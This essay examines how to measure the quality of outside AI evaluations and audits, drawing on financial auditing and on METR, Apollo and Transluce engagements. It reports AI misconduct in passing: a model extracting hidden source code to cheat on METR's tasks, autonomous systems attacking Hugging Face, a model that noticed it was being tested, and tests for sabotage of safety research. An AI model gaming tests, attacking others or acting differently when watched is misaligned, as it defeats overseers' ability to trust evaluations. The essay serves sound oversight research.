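# Measuring the quality of third-party AI evaluations and audits

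## What outside evaluators of AI do, and why their quality is hard to see

A third-party evaluation of an AI system is testing or review by an organisation that neither built the system nor buys it. The developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, do most of the safety testing of those models themselves and keep much of the evidence confidential, so governments, customers and the public cannot check that work directly. Some developers let outside evaluators examine part of the confidential material and publish their conclusions. The public then has to decide how far to trust the evaluator. Research on how to measure the quality of an evaluator's work has barely started for AI, and most of the evidence comes from older industries that use outside checkers, especially financial auditing.

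### Testing a model, reviewing claims, auditing a company

An outside evaluator's narrowest job is to test a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) roughly defines this as evaluating frontier models to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the finished model, to a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and to the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons towards an answer. METR then used a suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time.

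The model cheated too often for METR to estimate its time horizon reliably. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

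In a review of claims, the evaluator starts from the developer's own safety document and asks whether the evidence supports its conclusions. These reviews vary in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they called the result "relatively lightweight". In 2025, METR checked an earlier Anthropic risk report against internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

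An audit of the whole organisation is larger again. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, on the basis of deep access to non-public information. Their reason for going beyond the model is that harm can come from weak information security, from poor decisions by management, or from a model that the company uses internally and never releases. They grade audits on four assurance levels. The lowest, in their judgement, is the peak of current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. (Several of the contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, METR and Apollo Research among them, so they have a stake in the proposal.)

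The closest published example of such an audit is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examines how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which no test of a single model could have settled. METR had wide access to internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment addressed only one question about one company, whereas a full audit would also cover security and governance. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is broader but shallower, covering the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

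### Who does the work in late 2026, and on what terms

Until recently, outside testing often came at the end of development and lasted days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two of them with the chain of thought visible. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the year's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside a developer with access like that of employees. But its point about timing holds, because a test of the finished model cannot show what an earlier version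 did inside the company.

Anthropic went first with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, which announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment and desks, and use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require redactions. The company compares them to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside large banks.

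OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-like access there too. What followed was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors, each with its own agreed scope:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are to find out whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
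- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to intermediate versions of the model and to monitoring records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope, under which METR sets its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and to Mowshowitz this looks a lot like contract work.
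- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, covers the computing costs and decides on any request for further access.

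In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Both sides may well be right. Without a standard, "embedded" can describe both six weeks with a selection of tests and METR's position at Anthropic, so an outsider can learn little from the word alone about what an evaluator was able to see.

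Governments do some of this work themselves. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute placed four models in simulations of a research assistant's job at an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. *US to assess new AI models before their release* (The Star, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the US government evaluate new models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads that testing, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

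Professional-services firms have also begun to evaluate AI. Anthropic lists the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators, alongside SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The American accountants' professional body has joined with the firm AIUC to pair SOC 2 examinations, an established type of report on a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These firms have long experience of checking controls and documents, but it is unclear whether they can judge the behaviour of a frontier model. The technical nonprofits know how to test models but have less experience of checking controls and documents.

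A political agreement is likely to increase demand for all of them. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI companies had signed and that the commitments are voluntary. They include internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and the administration is considering whether to give them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an outside auditor or evaluator, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter entry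 rules. Her concern has still proved justified, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their embedded programmes to the accord but the access they grant differs widely.

### Why a reader cannot see the quality

Suppose two evaluators each examine the same hundred models, ten of which have a serious problem. The careful evaluator finds nine of the ten, the careless one finds two, and neither raises a false alarm. The careful evaluator then issues 91 clean reports (reports of no serious problem), one of which is wrong, and the careless evaluator issues 98, eight of which are wrong. In this invented example, a clean report from the careless evaluator is about seven times as likely to be wrong, but it looks the same as one from the careful evaluator and is still correct more than nine times in ten. Someone who relied on the careless evaluator for years might never have cause to complain,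 and a developer that wanted good news would prefer that evaluator.

Economists call services of this sort "credence goods", a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973 for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the usual example, because an owner whose car runs afterward still does not know whether it needed the new part. The quality of an AI evaluation may be even harder to judge. A flaw that the evaluator missed may never cause visible harm, or the developer may replace the model before it does. When harm does follow, it may come from something the evaluator had not agreed to examine. Most of the people who rely on the report did not order it, so they cannot question the evaluator or ask for more work.

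METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it can be for readers to tell a careful evaluation from a hasty one. METR looked for cheating and disclosed how much the result depended on it. A hastier evaluator could have run the same tasks, applied the same standard rule to whatever cheating it happened to notice, and published a single figure. Readers would have had no reason to doubt that figure, and might have found it more convincing than METR's three figures and a warning.

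### The comparison with financial auditing

Investors faced the same problem with company accounts long before AI. They cannot inspect a company's books, so the law requires listed companies to have an outside accounting firm examine them. The auditor tests a sample of transactions and controls and then signs an opinion. In the usual, favourable opinion, the auditor states that the financial statements present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which means high confidence but not a guarantee. An auditor who finds a serious misstatement can qualify the opinion or issue an adverse one, and an auditor who cannot get enough evidence can decline to give any opinion. Almost all opinions on large listed companies are favourable, so they give investors little help in telling a thorough audit from a poor one.

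The collapse of the American energy company Enron showed the harm this can do. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given favourable opinions throughout that period. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Investors learned that the opinions were unreliable only when the company collapsed. WorldCom, a telecommunications company and another Andersen client, failed in July 2002, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law later that month.

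Until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American accounting firms had largely policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB registers these firms, writes the standards for their audits, inspects samples of their work and can fine or bar them. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers, which investors never see. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

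As in financial auditing, the company under examination picks its examiner, the evidence is confidential, and outside readers see only the conclusion. Money matters less in AI so far, since METR is funded by donations and Transluce is working at OpenAI without pay. But METR also receives model access and free usage from developers, and a developer that can withhold access has leverage over an evaluator, much as a paying client does over an accounting firm.

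AI evaluation differs greatly from auditing, though, in ways that directly affect how its quality can be measured. Auditors work to detailed standards, and an inspector can check whether a given audit met them. AI evaluators have few such standards. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but that standard covers the terms of an engagement, not how to test a model well. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, complained at a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare.

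The small number of AI evaluations also makes their quality hard to measure. American accounting firms sign thousands of opinions on listed companies every year, all on much the same question, so researchers can look for patterns across firms and over time. Only a few evaluators examine the few frontier AI developers, and almost every engagement has its own scope. Nobody could confidently estimate an evaluator's failure rate from five published reports.

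AI systems also change all the time, through updates to the model and to the software around it, whereas last year's financial accounts stay the same and a second auditor can go back to them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A model may also react to being tested. Apollo Research found that a model called Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors but remarked far more often that it might be in a test. In one case it greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo therefore lowered its confidence in the good result.

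## What it means for an evaluation to be good

Accounting researchers have argued for decades about what makes an audit good. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, gave one of the definitions they cite most: audit quality is the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. For AI, the breach becomes a serious problem with a model or with a developer's safety claims. The probability is then a product of two others:

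quality = chance of finding a problem that exists × chance of reporting it once found

An evaluator that finds 70% of serious problems and reports 90% of those it finds has a quality of 63%, the share of all serious problems that it reports. One that finds 90% and reports 70% of those has the same quality. More skill, time or access would help the first evaluator, while the second needs more independence from the developer.

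*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) quotes DeAngelo's full wording, which makes this a "market assessed" probability, meaning what investors believe about the auditor. Investors cannot watch the audit, so they rely on the firm's reputation. That can mislead them, as it did when they trusted Arthur Andersen until Enron collapsed. A measure of evaluators therefore has to estimate the actual probability rather than investors' belief about it.

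### What a clean report is worth

The definition determines how much a clean report should reassure a reader. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 have a serious hidden problem. A strong evaluator finds 70% of these problems, and a weak one finds 20%. Both report 90% of the problems they find and wrongly flag 5% of the sound models.

| | Strong evaluator | Weak evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found, out of 200 | 140 | 40 |
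| Problems reported | 126 | 36 |
| Clean reports on models with a problem | 74 | 164 |
| Clean reports on sound models, out of 800 | 760 | 760 |
| All clean reports | 834 | 924 |
| Chance of a problem after a clean report | 74 ÷ 834 = 8.9% | 164 ÷ 924 = 17.7% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in one line. For the strong evaluator:

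P(problem | clean) = (0.2 × 0.37) ÷ (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09

Here 0.37 is the share of problems that the evaluator fails to report (1 − 0.63), and 0.95 is the share of sound models that it passes. A clean report from the weak evaluator lowers the chance of a serious problem from 20% to about 18%, so it is little evidence that a model is sound. A clean report from the strong evaluator lowers the chance to about 9%, which means that about one in eleven of the models that it passes still has a serious problem.

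These results depend on the models as well as on the evaluator. Simunic and Stein made the same kind of calculation for company accounts. In their example, an auditor who catches 90% of material errors reduces the chance of one from 20% to about 2%, or from 50% to about 9%. They therefore separate the credibility of the auditor, which is the 90%, from the credibility of the accounts, which also depends on who prepared them.

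Simunic and Stein also assumed that auditors never raise false alarms, because an auditor who sees signs of an error will keep testing until the doubt is settled. That may be reasonable for a set of accounts, but an AI evaluator with three days of access often cannot continue testing for that long.

### False alarms, scope and severity

DeAngelo's formula has no term for false alarms, so an evaluator who flagged every model would score 100%. In the example above, 40 of the strong evaluator's 166 warnings are false, compared with 40 of the weak evaluator's 76. A developer could reasonably ignore the weak evaluator's warnings, since more than half of them are false.

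Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows why the false alarm rate also affects how strongly a clean result suggests that a model is safe. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses.) If a procedure elicits harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, then a failure to elicit it from a given model cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the procedure succeeds on 90% of both, a failure is no evidence either way. Kaur's numbers are illustrative, but they show a problem with the common practice of reporting only how often an attack succeeds. Measuring an evaluator's quality requires knowing at least how often it reports real problems and how often it reports problems that do not exist.

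The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on what the evaluator was supposed to examine. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion about a whole company that rests on an examination of one part. For example, an evaluator might correctly find that a developer's flagship product is well controlled, while the real danger is an internal research model with wider permissions. The probability of detecting a problem therefore means little until someone has specified which problems count.

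Some problems matter more than others. An evaluator that finds nine minor flaws but misses a model's willingness to sabotage its developer has found 90% of the problems, but few people would call that a good evaluation. Financial auditors handle this through materiality, which means that an error counts if it is large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. AI evaluation has no agreed threshold like this. Evaluators also need to be more reliable when a missed problem would do more harm. In Simunic and Stein's illustration, when the loss from an undetected error doubles, investors want an auditor who catches 99% of errors instead of 95%.

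### What quality is easily confused with

A safe model does not show that its evaluator was good. *A review of archival auditing research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) gives the other widely used definition of audit quality, "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", and warns that reporting quality also depends on the company's own reporting systems. A careful company with a mediocre auditor may well publish better accounts than a sloppy company with an excellent one. Similarly, a developer's long run without incidents may reflect its own safety work, or luck.

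Compliance with a standard is close to quality but not the same thing. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) cites survey evidence that individual investors look for competence in an auditor, whereas audit professionals look for compliance with auditing standards. The essay *What exactly do we mean by audit quality?* (2023) gives reasons to doubt the professionals' view. Auditing standards mostly set out principles and give no clear rule for when an auditor has enough evidence, so inspectors and auditors can disagree in good faith about the same work. The essay adds that the link between flaws in the audit process and wrong audit opinions is "more a matter of faith than established fact".

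A deficient audit can still reach the right conclusion. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) reports that PCAOB inspectors found 4,412 deficient audits between 2004 and 2021, which led to only 233 corrections of company accounts. Doxey and colleagues take this as a sign that material errors are rare. We would also expect few corrections if most accounts were sound to begin with, because an auditor who gathered too little evidence would still usually be right.

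An evaluator with good access can still do a poor evaluation, but some rating schemes put access and results on one scale. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), the lowest of four ratings means that the evaluator had inadequate access, and the next means that it had adequate access and found the system below baseline industry expectations. Inadequate access at any one stage of the system's life cycle reduces the overall rating to the lowest level. This gives developers a good reason to grant access, but a reader who sees only the rating could mistake a secretive developer for a dangerous one. Buck, of the AI safety research group Redwood, wrote on the forum LessWrong that AI Lab Watch, a site that scores developers, gave Google a lower security score because Google had disclosed little, and that some people at Google DeepMind found the scores less credible as a result.

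A report can also be useful without being rigorous, or rigorous without being useful. Doxey and colleagues asked 17 members of company audit committees, the board members who choose and oversee the auditor, to choose between pairs of imaginary audit teams. Past accuracy influenced their choices most, followed by how well the team communicated, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Clear communication is valuable, but it is also easier to judge than accuracy, so a fluent evaluator may get credit for rigour that it does not have.

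### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, the most developed attempt to define how much readers can conclude from an AI audit. Each level specifies how long the audit lasts, how much access the auditors have and which methods they use, and lists what the audit should be able to catch.

| Level | Time and access | What it should catch | What it can still miss |
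|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions from outside, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the models' internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
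| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

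Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at Level 1, $1 million or more at Level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

The levels are useful because a reader who knows that an audit was at Level 1 knows that the auditor took most of the company's statements on trust. But a level only describes what an audit aims to achieve. The third column lists what competent auditors should catch with that much time and access, and nobody has measured how often they do. Two teams could each carry out a Level 1 audit by spending three weeks with the same model and documents, even if one of them wrote weak prompts and misread the answers. On a question that both levels cover, a careful Level 1 audit might easily be more reliable than a careless Level 2 audit.

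Brundage and colleagues also describe a level as a measure of how confident the auditor is in its conclusions. That confidence is useful only if it matches the auditor's track record, and frontier AI auditors have almost no track record yet. The proposal treats rigour as a separate requirement and does not present the levels as grades for the auditor's work. The levels are not grades for the developer either, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

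### Four hard cases

Doxey and colleagues discuss a thought experiment that critics use against judging audits by their results. Auditor A does almost no work, Auditor B carries out a thorough audit, and both sign a favourable opinion. The accounts are sound, so both opinions are correct, and A's audit cost less. DeAngelo's definition distinguishes the two audits because it concerns whether the auditor would have found a problem if there had been one. Auditor A had almost no chance of doing so. The international forum of audit regulators, which Doxey and colleagues quote, similarly asks whether the auditor followed the standards that put it in a position "to detect a material misstatement, in the event one exists".

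Doxey and colleagues, who define quality as accuracy, reply that the worry about Auditor A is a worry about accuracy. They argue that if A continues this way, it will eventually pass accounts that are wrong, and those errors will appear in its record. This is a fair answer for financial auditing, but it helps much less with AI, where records are still short and a careless evaluator of five sound models would have a perfect one.

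A rigorous evaluation of a narrow question is good as long as its conclusion is equally narrow. For example, an evaluator might show convincingly that a model cannot help a novice carry out a particular cyberattack. Such a test is likely to detect that kind of problem but cannot detect others. If the developer then announces that outside experts found the model safe, the developer is at fault for overstating the result. The evaluator shares the blame if its own summary encouraged that interpretation, or if it let the developer steer it away from the questions that mattered.

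An evaluator that is not allowed to publish bad news scores zero on DeAngelo's definition, however many problems it finds. The developer may still benefit, because it can fix the problems in private. The effect on readers depends largely on what replaces the bad report. Suppose that an evaluator of the 1,000 models in the earlier example finds 95% of the 200 problems, wrongly flags 5% of the sound models, and must stay silent whenever it flags something. It publishes 770 clean reports, of which only 10 are wrong, so its clean reports are very reliable. Of the 230 models on which it publishes nothing, 190 have a serious problem. A reader who knew that those evaluations had taken place could infer that a model without a report probably has a serious problem, which is a good argument for announcing every evaluation when it begins. If the evaluator has to publish a bland summary instead of staying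 silent, readers can no longer make that inference.

The hardest case is a problem that no method available at the time could have found. Kaur calculates how easily this can happen with rare harms. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a model that misbehaves at some unacceptable rate from one that misbehaves half as often, and runs 520 test prompts without seeing any harm. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, this result cuts the odds that the model is the worse one by a factor of about 14. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the odds fall by only about a quarter. If it is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harm would not halve the odds. Kaur's bound assumes independent trials, and a procedure that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply would do better. An evaluator who had such a procedure but used a standard list of prompts has less of an excuse for missing the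 problem.

This case shows why a failed product need not mean a failed audit. *What exactly do we mean by audit quality?* argues that an auditor can follow the standards in good faith and still miss fraud, and that the miss is a definite audit failure only if the auditor was negligent. By that test, it estimates that under 1% of audits in the United States are proven failures. That figure comes from lawsuits and enforcement actions, so it excludes undiscovered failures. Simunic and Stein illustrate the distinction with numbers. If investors expect an auditor to catch 90% of errors and it does, a few of its favourable opinions will still be wrong, but the auditor is not liable. If they expect 99% and it catches only 90%, they face a 9% risk where they thought they had accepted 1%, and a court should find the auditor negligent.

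It makes sense to judge AI evaluations by two standards. A reader deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know the evaluator's actual chance of finding a problem, even if that chance is low through no fault of the evaluator. A regulator deciding whether to keep using the evaluator should compare its work with the best anyone could have done at the time, within the agreed scope. An evaluator can do well by the regulator's standard and still give the reader little reassurance. In that case, an honest report would state which problems the evaluation had no realistic chance of finding.

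### Structure, process and outcome

Nobody can directly observe the probability in DeAngelo's definition. Doxey and colleagues call this the measurability paradox, because checking whether an opinion was right requires knowing the true state of the accounts, and anyone who knew that beforehand would not have needed an audit. Measures of quality therefore have to be indirect. Health care faced a similar problem much earlier, and Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005) sorted the possible measures into three kinds that researchers still use.

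Structure covers the setting of care, such as equipment, staff qualifications and organisation. It is fairly concrete and easy to check, but Donabedian warned that its link to good care was often not well established. In AI evaluation, structure includes the evaluator's hours, credentials and access, and the fees and contract terms that affect whether the evaluator is free to report what it finds.

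Process is what the doctor does. Judging it means asking whether the examination was complete, the diagnosis justified and the operation competent. An inspector who reads an AI evaluator's working papers is judging process, and so is a reader who checks whether a published report explains its methods, though the reader has much less information. One weakness of judging process is that reviewers often have only the written record, and may grade the record instead of the care. Another is that sound reasoning can start from bad data. Donabedian cites a hospital whose pathologist reported an abnormality of the womb lining in 60 to 65% of one kind of tissue sample, when the true figure was between 5 and 8%. A physician who acted sensibly on those reports would have looked competent, and so would an AI evaluator who reasoned carefully from wrong figures that a developer had supplied.

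Outcomes are what happens to the patient. Donabedian called them the "ultimate validators" of quality, but they can take decades to appear and depend on much besides the care. They also reflect both the power of medical science and how well the doctor applied it. The equivalent for an AI evaluator is what people discover about a model after a clean report. A problem discovered then may be one the evaluator should have found, or one that no method could have found.

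Repeated evaluations and planted faults fit this scheme less neatly. A second evaluator who repeats the work provides a result to compare with the original, though both may be wrong. A planted fault avoids the measurability paradox because the tester already knows the right answer. Donabedian similarly suggested using hypothetical cases to see what doctors could do. He distinguished a doctor's capacity to give good care from the care that patients actually receive, and the same distinction applies to evaluators, who may work harder than usual if they suspect a test.

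## Counting inputs: hours, staff, credentials and access

Inputs are the easiest part of an evaluation to measure. Anyone with the timesheets can add up the hours without knowing whether the conclusion was right. US regulators spent more than fifteen years on a plan to publish figures like these about auditors, then withdrew it.

In October 2008, an advisory committee to the US Treasury recommended that the PCAOB look into "key indicators of audit quality" that accounting firms would have to publish. The PCAOB's *Concept Release on Audit Quality Indicators* (2015) described 28 candidates, chosen from about 70. Twelve concern the people who do the audit, and these include most of the input measures, such as the number of staff per partner, the partners' workload, and the staff's experience, turnover and training. Eight concern the firm's processes, including how it pays for quality and how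 it does in inspections. The other eight concern results, such as corrected accounts and lawsuits.

The PCAOB wrote that these indicators might be most useful for prompting questions, and that they were not formulas or benchmarks. For example, an audit committee that saw one partner supervising unusually many junior staff could ask the firm why.

### The American rule that never took effect

The PCAOB proposed a binding rule in April 2024 and adopted it that November. It would have applied to about 210 accounting firms and about 3,400 audits of larger listed companies. The PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) sets out eight metrics.

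| Metric | What firms would have reported |
|---|---|
| Partner and manager involvement | Hours worked by senior staff relative to junior staff |
| Workload | Average weekly hours of senior staff, across all their work |
| Training | Average training hours per year |
| Experience | Average years that senior staff had worked at an accounting firm |
| Industry experience | Average years that senior staff had worked in the client's industry |
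| Retention | How many senior staff stayed with the firm |
| Timing of the work | Percentage of hours worked before and after the client's year end |
| Restatement history | Corrections, over three years, to accounts the firm had audited |

Only the restatement history measures an outcome. Firms would have reported most of the figures for each audit as well as for the whole firm, with up to 1,000 characters of explanation.

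After complaints about its first draft, the PCAOB dropped four other metrics, including the hours spent on the riskiest parts of the accounts. Dropping the hours metric was a loss, because a reader would learn more from knowing whether the auditor had looked where problems were likely than from the team's average years of experience. The PCAOB also stopped using the name "audit quality indicators", which might suggest that numbers could capture quality. It conceded that a metric can rise without quality improving, and that nobody can directly measure professional scepticism, an auditor's habit of questioning what the client says.

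It argued for publication because shareholders have almost no information when they vote on the choice of auditor. The largest firms already publish some figures voluntarily, but each firm defines them in its own way, can change the definitions at any time and rarely reports on individual audits. In the PCAOB's *Statement on Concept Release on Audit Quality Indicators*, a board member had hoped that indicators would allow firms to "compete on quality rather than price".

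The firms replied that the numbers would mislead people. In a letter quoted in *PCAOB Pulls Rules on Audit Firm Metrics* (Bramwell, 2025), KPMG objected to metrics "that do not necessarily correlate with audit quality". PwC (2024) gave the example of an investor who learns that an auditor did 65% of its work before the year end, when the firm's average was 80%. The auditor may have planned badly or responded sensibly to something that came up late, and the investor has no way to ask. PwC also pointed out that the training metric would count only courses that earn formal credits. State licensing rules already require a minimum number of those credits, so most firms would look much the same.

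Cost was another objection. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, argued that the rule would drive small and midsized firms out of auditing listed companies, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics*. The PCAOB estimated a one-off cost of $371 million to $512 million if every firm built a new reporting system from scratch, but expected the actual cost to be far lower. In a survey of 100 institutional investors, commissioned by an industry group, 83% wanted more information about audits, but 83% also agreed that publication for individual audits should be voluntary and that requiring it could have unintended consequences.

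The firms were right that the metrics do not necessarily reflect quality, as the PCAOB had said. That is a good reason not to rank auditors by them but a weaker reason to keep them private, especially when PwC already publishes more than 20 similar figures and considers such figures when it analyses what drives quality in its own audits.

The PCAOB withdrew the rule on 11 February 2025, before the Securities and Exchange Commission had voted on it. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025) gives no reason. *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* (Ho, 2025) connected the decision with the new administration's deregulatory agenda. The PCAOB told Ho that it would keep working on the project, but Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of its board, thought the rule "almost certainly dead". The withdrawal is therefore little evidence about the metrics themselves,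 and it deprived researchers of data they could have used to test them.

### What other countries have tried

Other countries have mostly collected such figures without publishing them. The PCAOB cites a 2022 survey in which Accountancy Europe, a federation of accountants' bodies, described initiatives in ten countries. South Africa's regulator asks the auditors of listed companies to submit indicators, Canada's ran a pilot with audit committees, and Britain's consulted in 2022 on publishing indicators for the largest firms. Public reporting was encouraged or expected in about half of the initiatives.

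Most of the evidence on publication comes from transparency reports, in which accounting firms describe their own organisation and controls. These reports are less standardised than a set of metrics. Deumes and colleagues (2012) found no association between what firms in the European Union disclosed in them and the usual signs of audit quality. Johl and colleagues (2021) found that audit quality improved at the affected firms after Australia made the reports compulsory. Both findings could be correct, since an obligation to publish may make a firm more careful even if outsiders learn little from the reports. Outsiders may not read them anyway. The investors and audit committee chairs whom the British regulator surveyed in 2019 either did not know about the reports or saw little use for them.

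### Whether more input finds more problems

Judging an evaluator by its inputs assumes that evaluators who put in more find more problems, that everyone counts inputs the same way, and that nobody adjusts the count for its own sake. Accounting researchers have concentrated on the first assumption. They can seldom observe the problems directly, so they use substitutes such as later corrections to the accounts and "discretionary accruals", the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain. Unusually large discretionary accruals suggest that managers are manipulating the figures.

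Some of the most direct evidence on hours comes from Caramanis and Lennox (2008), who studied the hours worked on nearly 10,000 financial audits in Greece. Where auditors had worked fewer hours, unexplained accruals were more likely to inflate profits, and companies were more likely to adjust their earnings upward to avoid reporting a loss. This supports the view that auditors who spend less time catch fewer problems.

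But hours also depend on the client. Suppose auditors spend 1,000 hours on each of 100 simple companies and 5,000 hours on each of 100 complicated ones, and miss serious errors at two of the simple companies and six of the complicated ones. The extra hours may have prevented dozens of further misses, but a comparison that ignored complexity would suggest that more work makes an audit worse. Fees are an even worse measure because they can compensate the firm for the risk of being sued as well as for its hours. A firm may therefore charge a client with a higher risk of lawsuits more without doing any more work.

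The same difficulty affects the best-known finding in this field, that clients of the largest accounting firms have more reliable accounts. DeAngelo's explanation was that a firm with many clients has more to lose if caught hiding a problem for one of them. But the largest firms also have the largest clients, which differ from small companies in many ways. Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011) therefore matched clients of the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) with similar clients of smaller firms. On three measures, including discretionary accruals, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the original difference largely reflected characteristics of the clients, especially their size.

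DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017) replied that this kind of matching is sensitive to researchers' choices, such as how close a match has to be. They tried many random combinations of those choices on four measures of audit quality. For most measures, the majority of combinations still showed an advantage for the largest firms. Their argument is stronger, because a result that holds across many designs deserves more trust than one that depends on a few. However, the raw comparison remains flawed because it gives auditors credit for the clients they happen to have. Studies of this type also cannot settle the question for the very largest companies, since hardly any of them use a small auditor.

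For individual inputs, the PCAOB's review of the research in its 2024 release gives a patchy picture:

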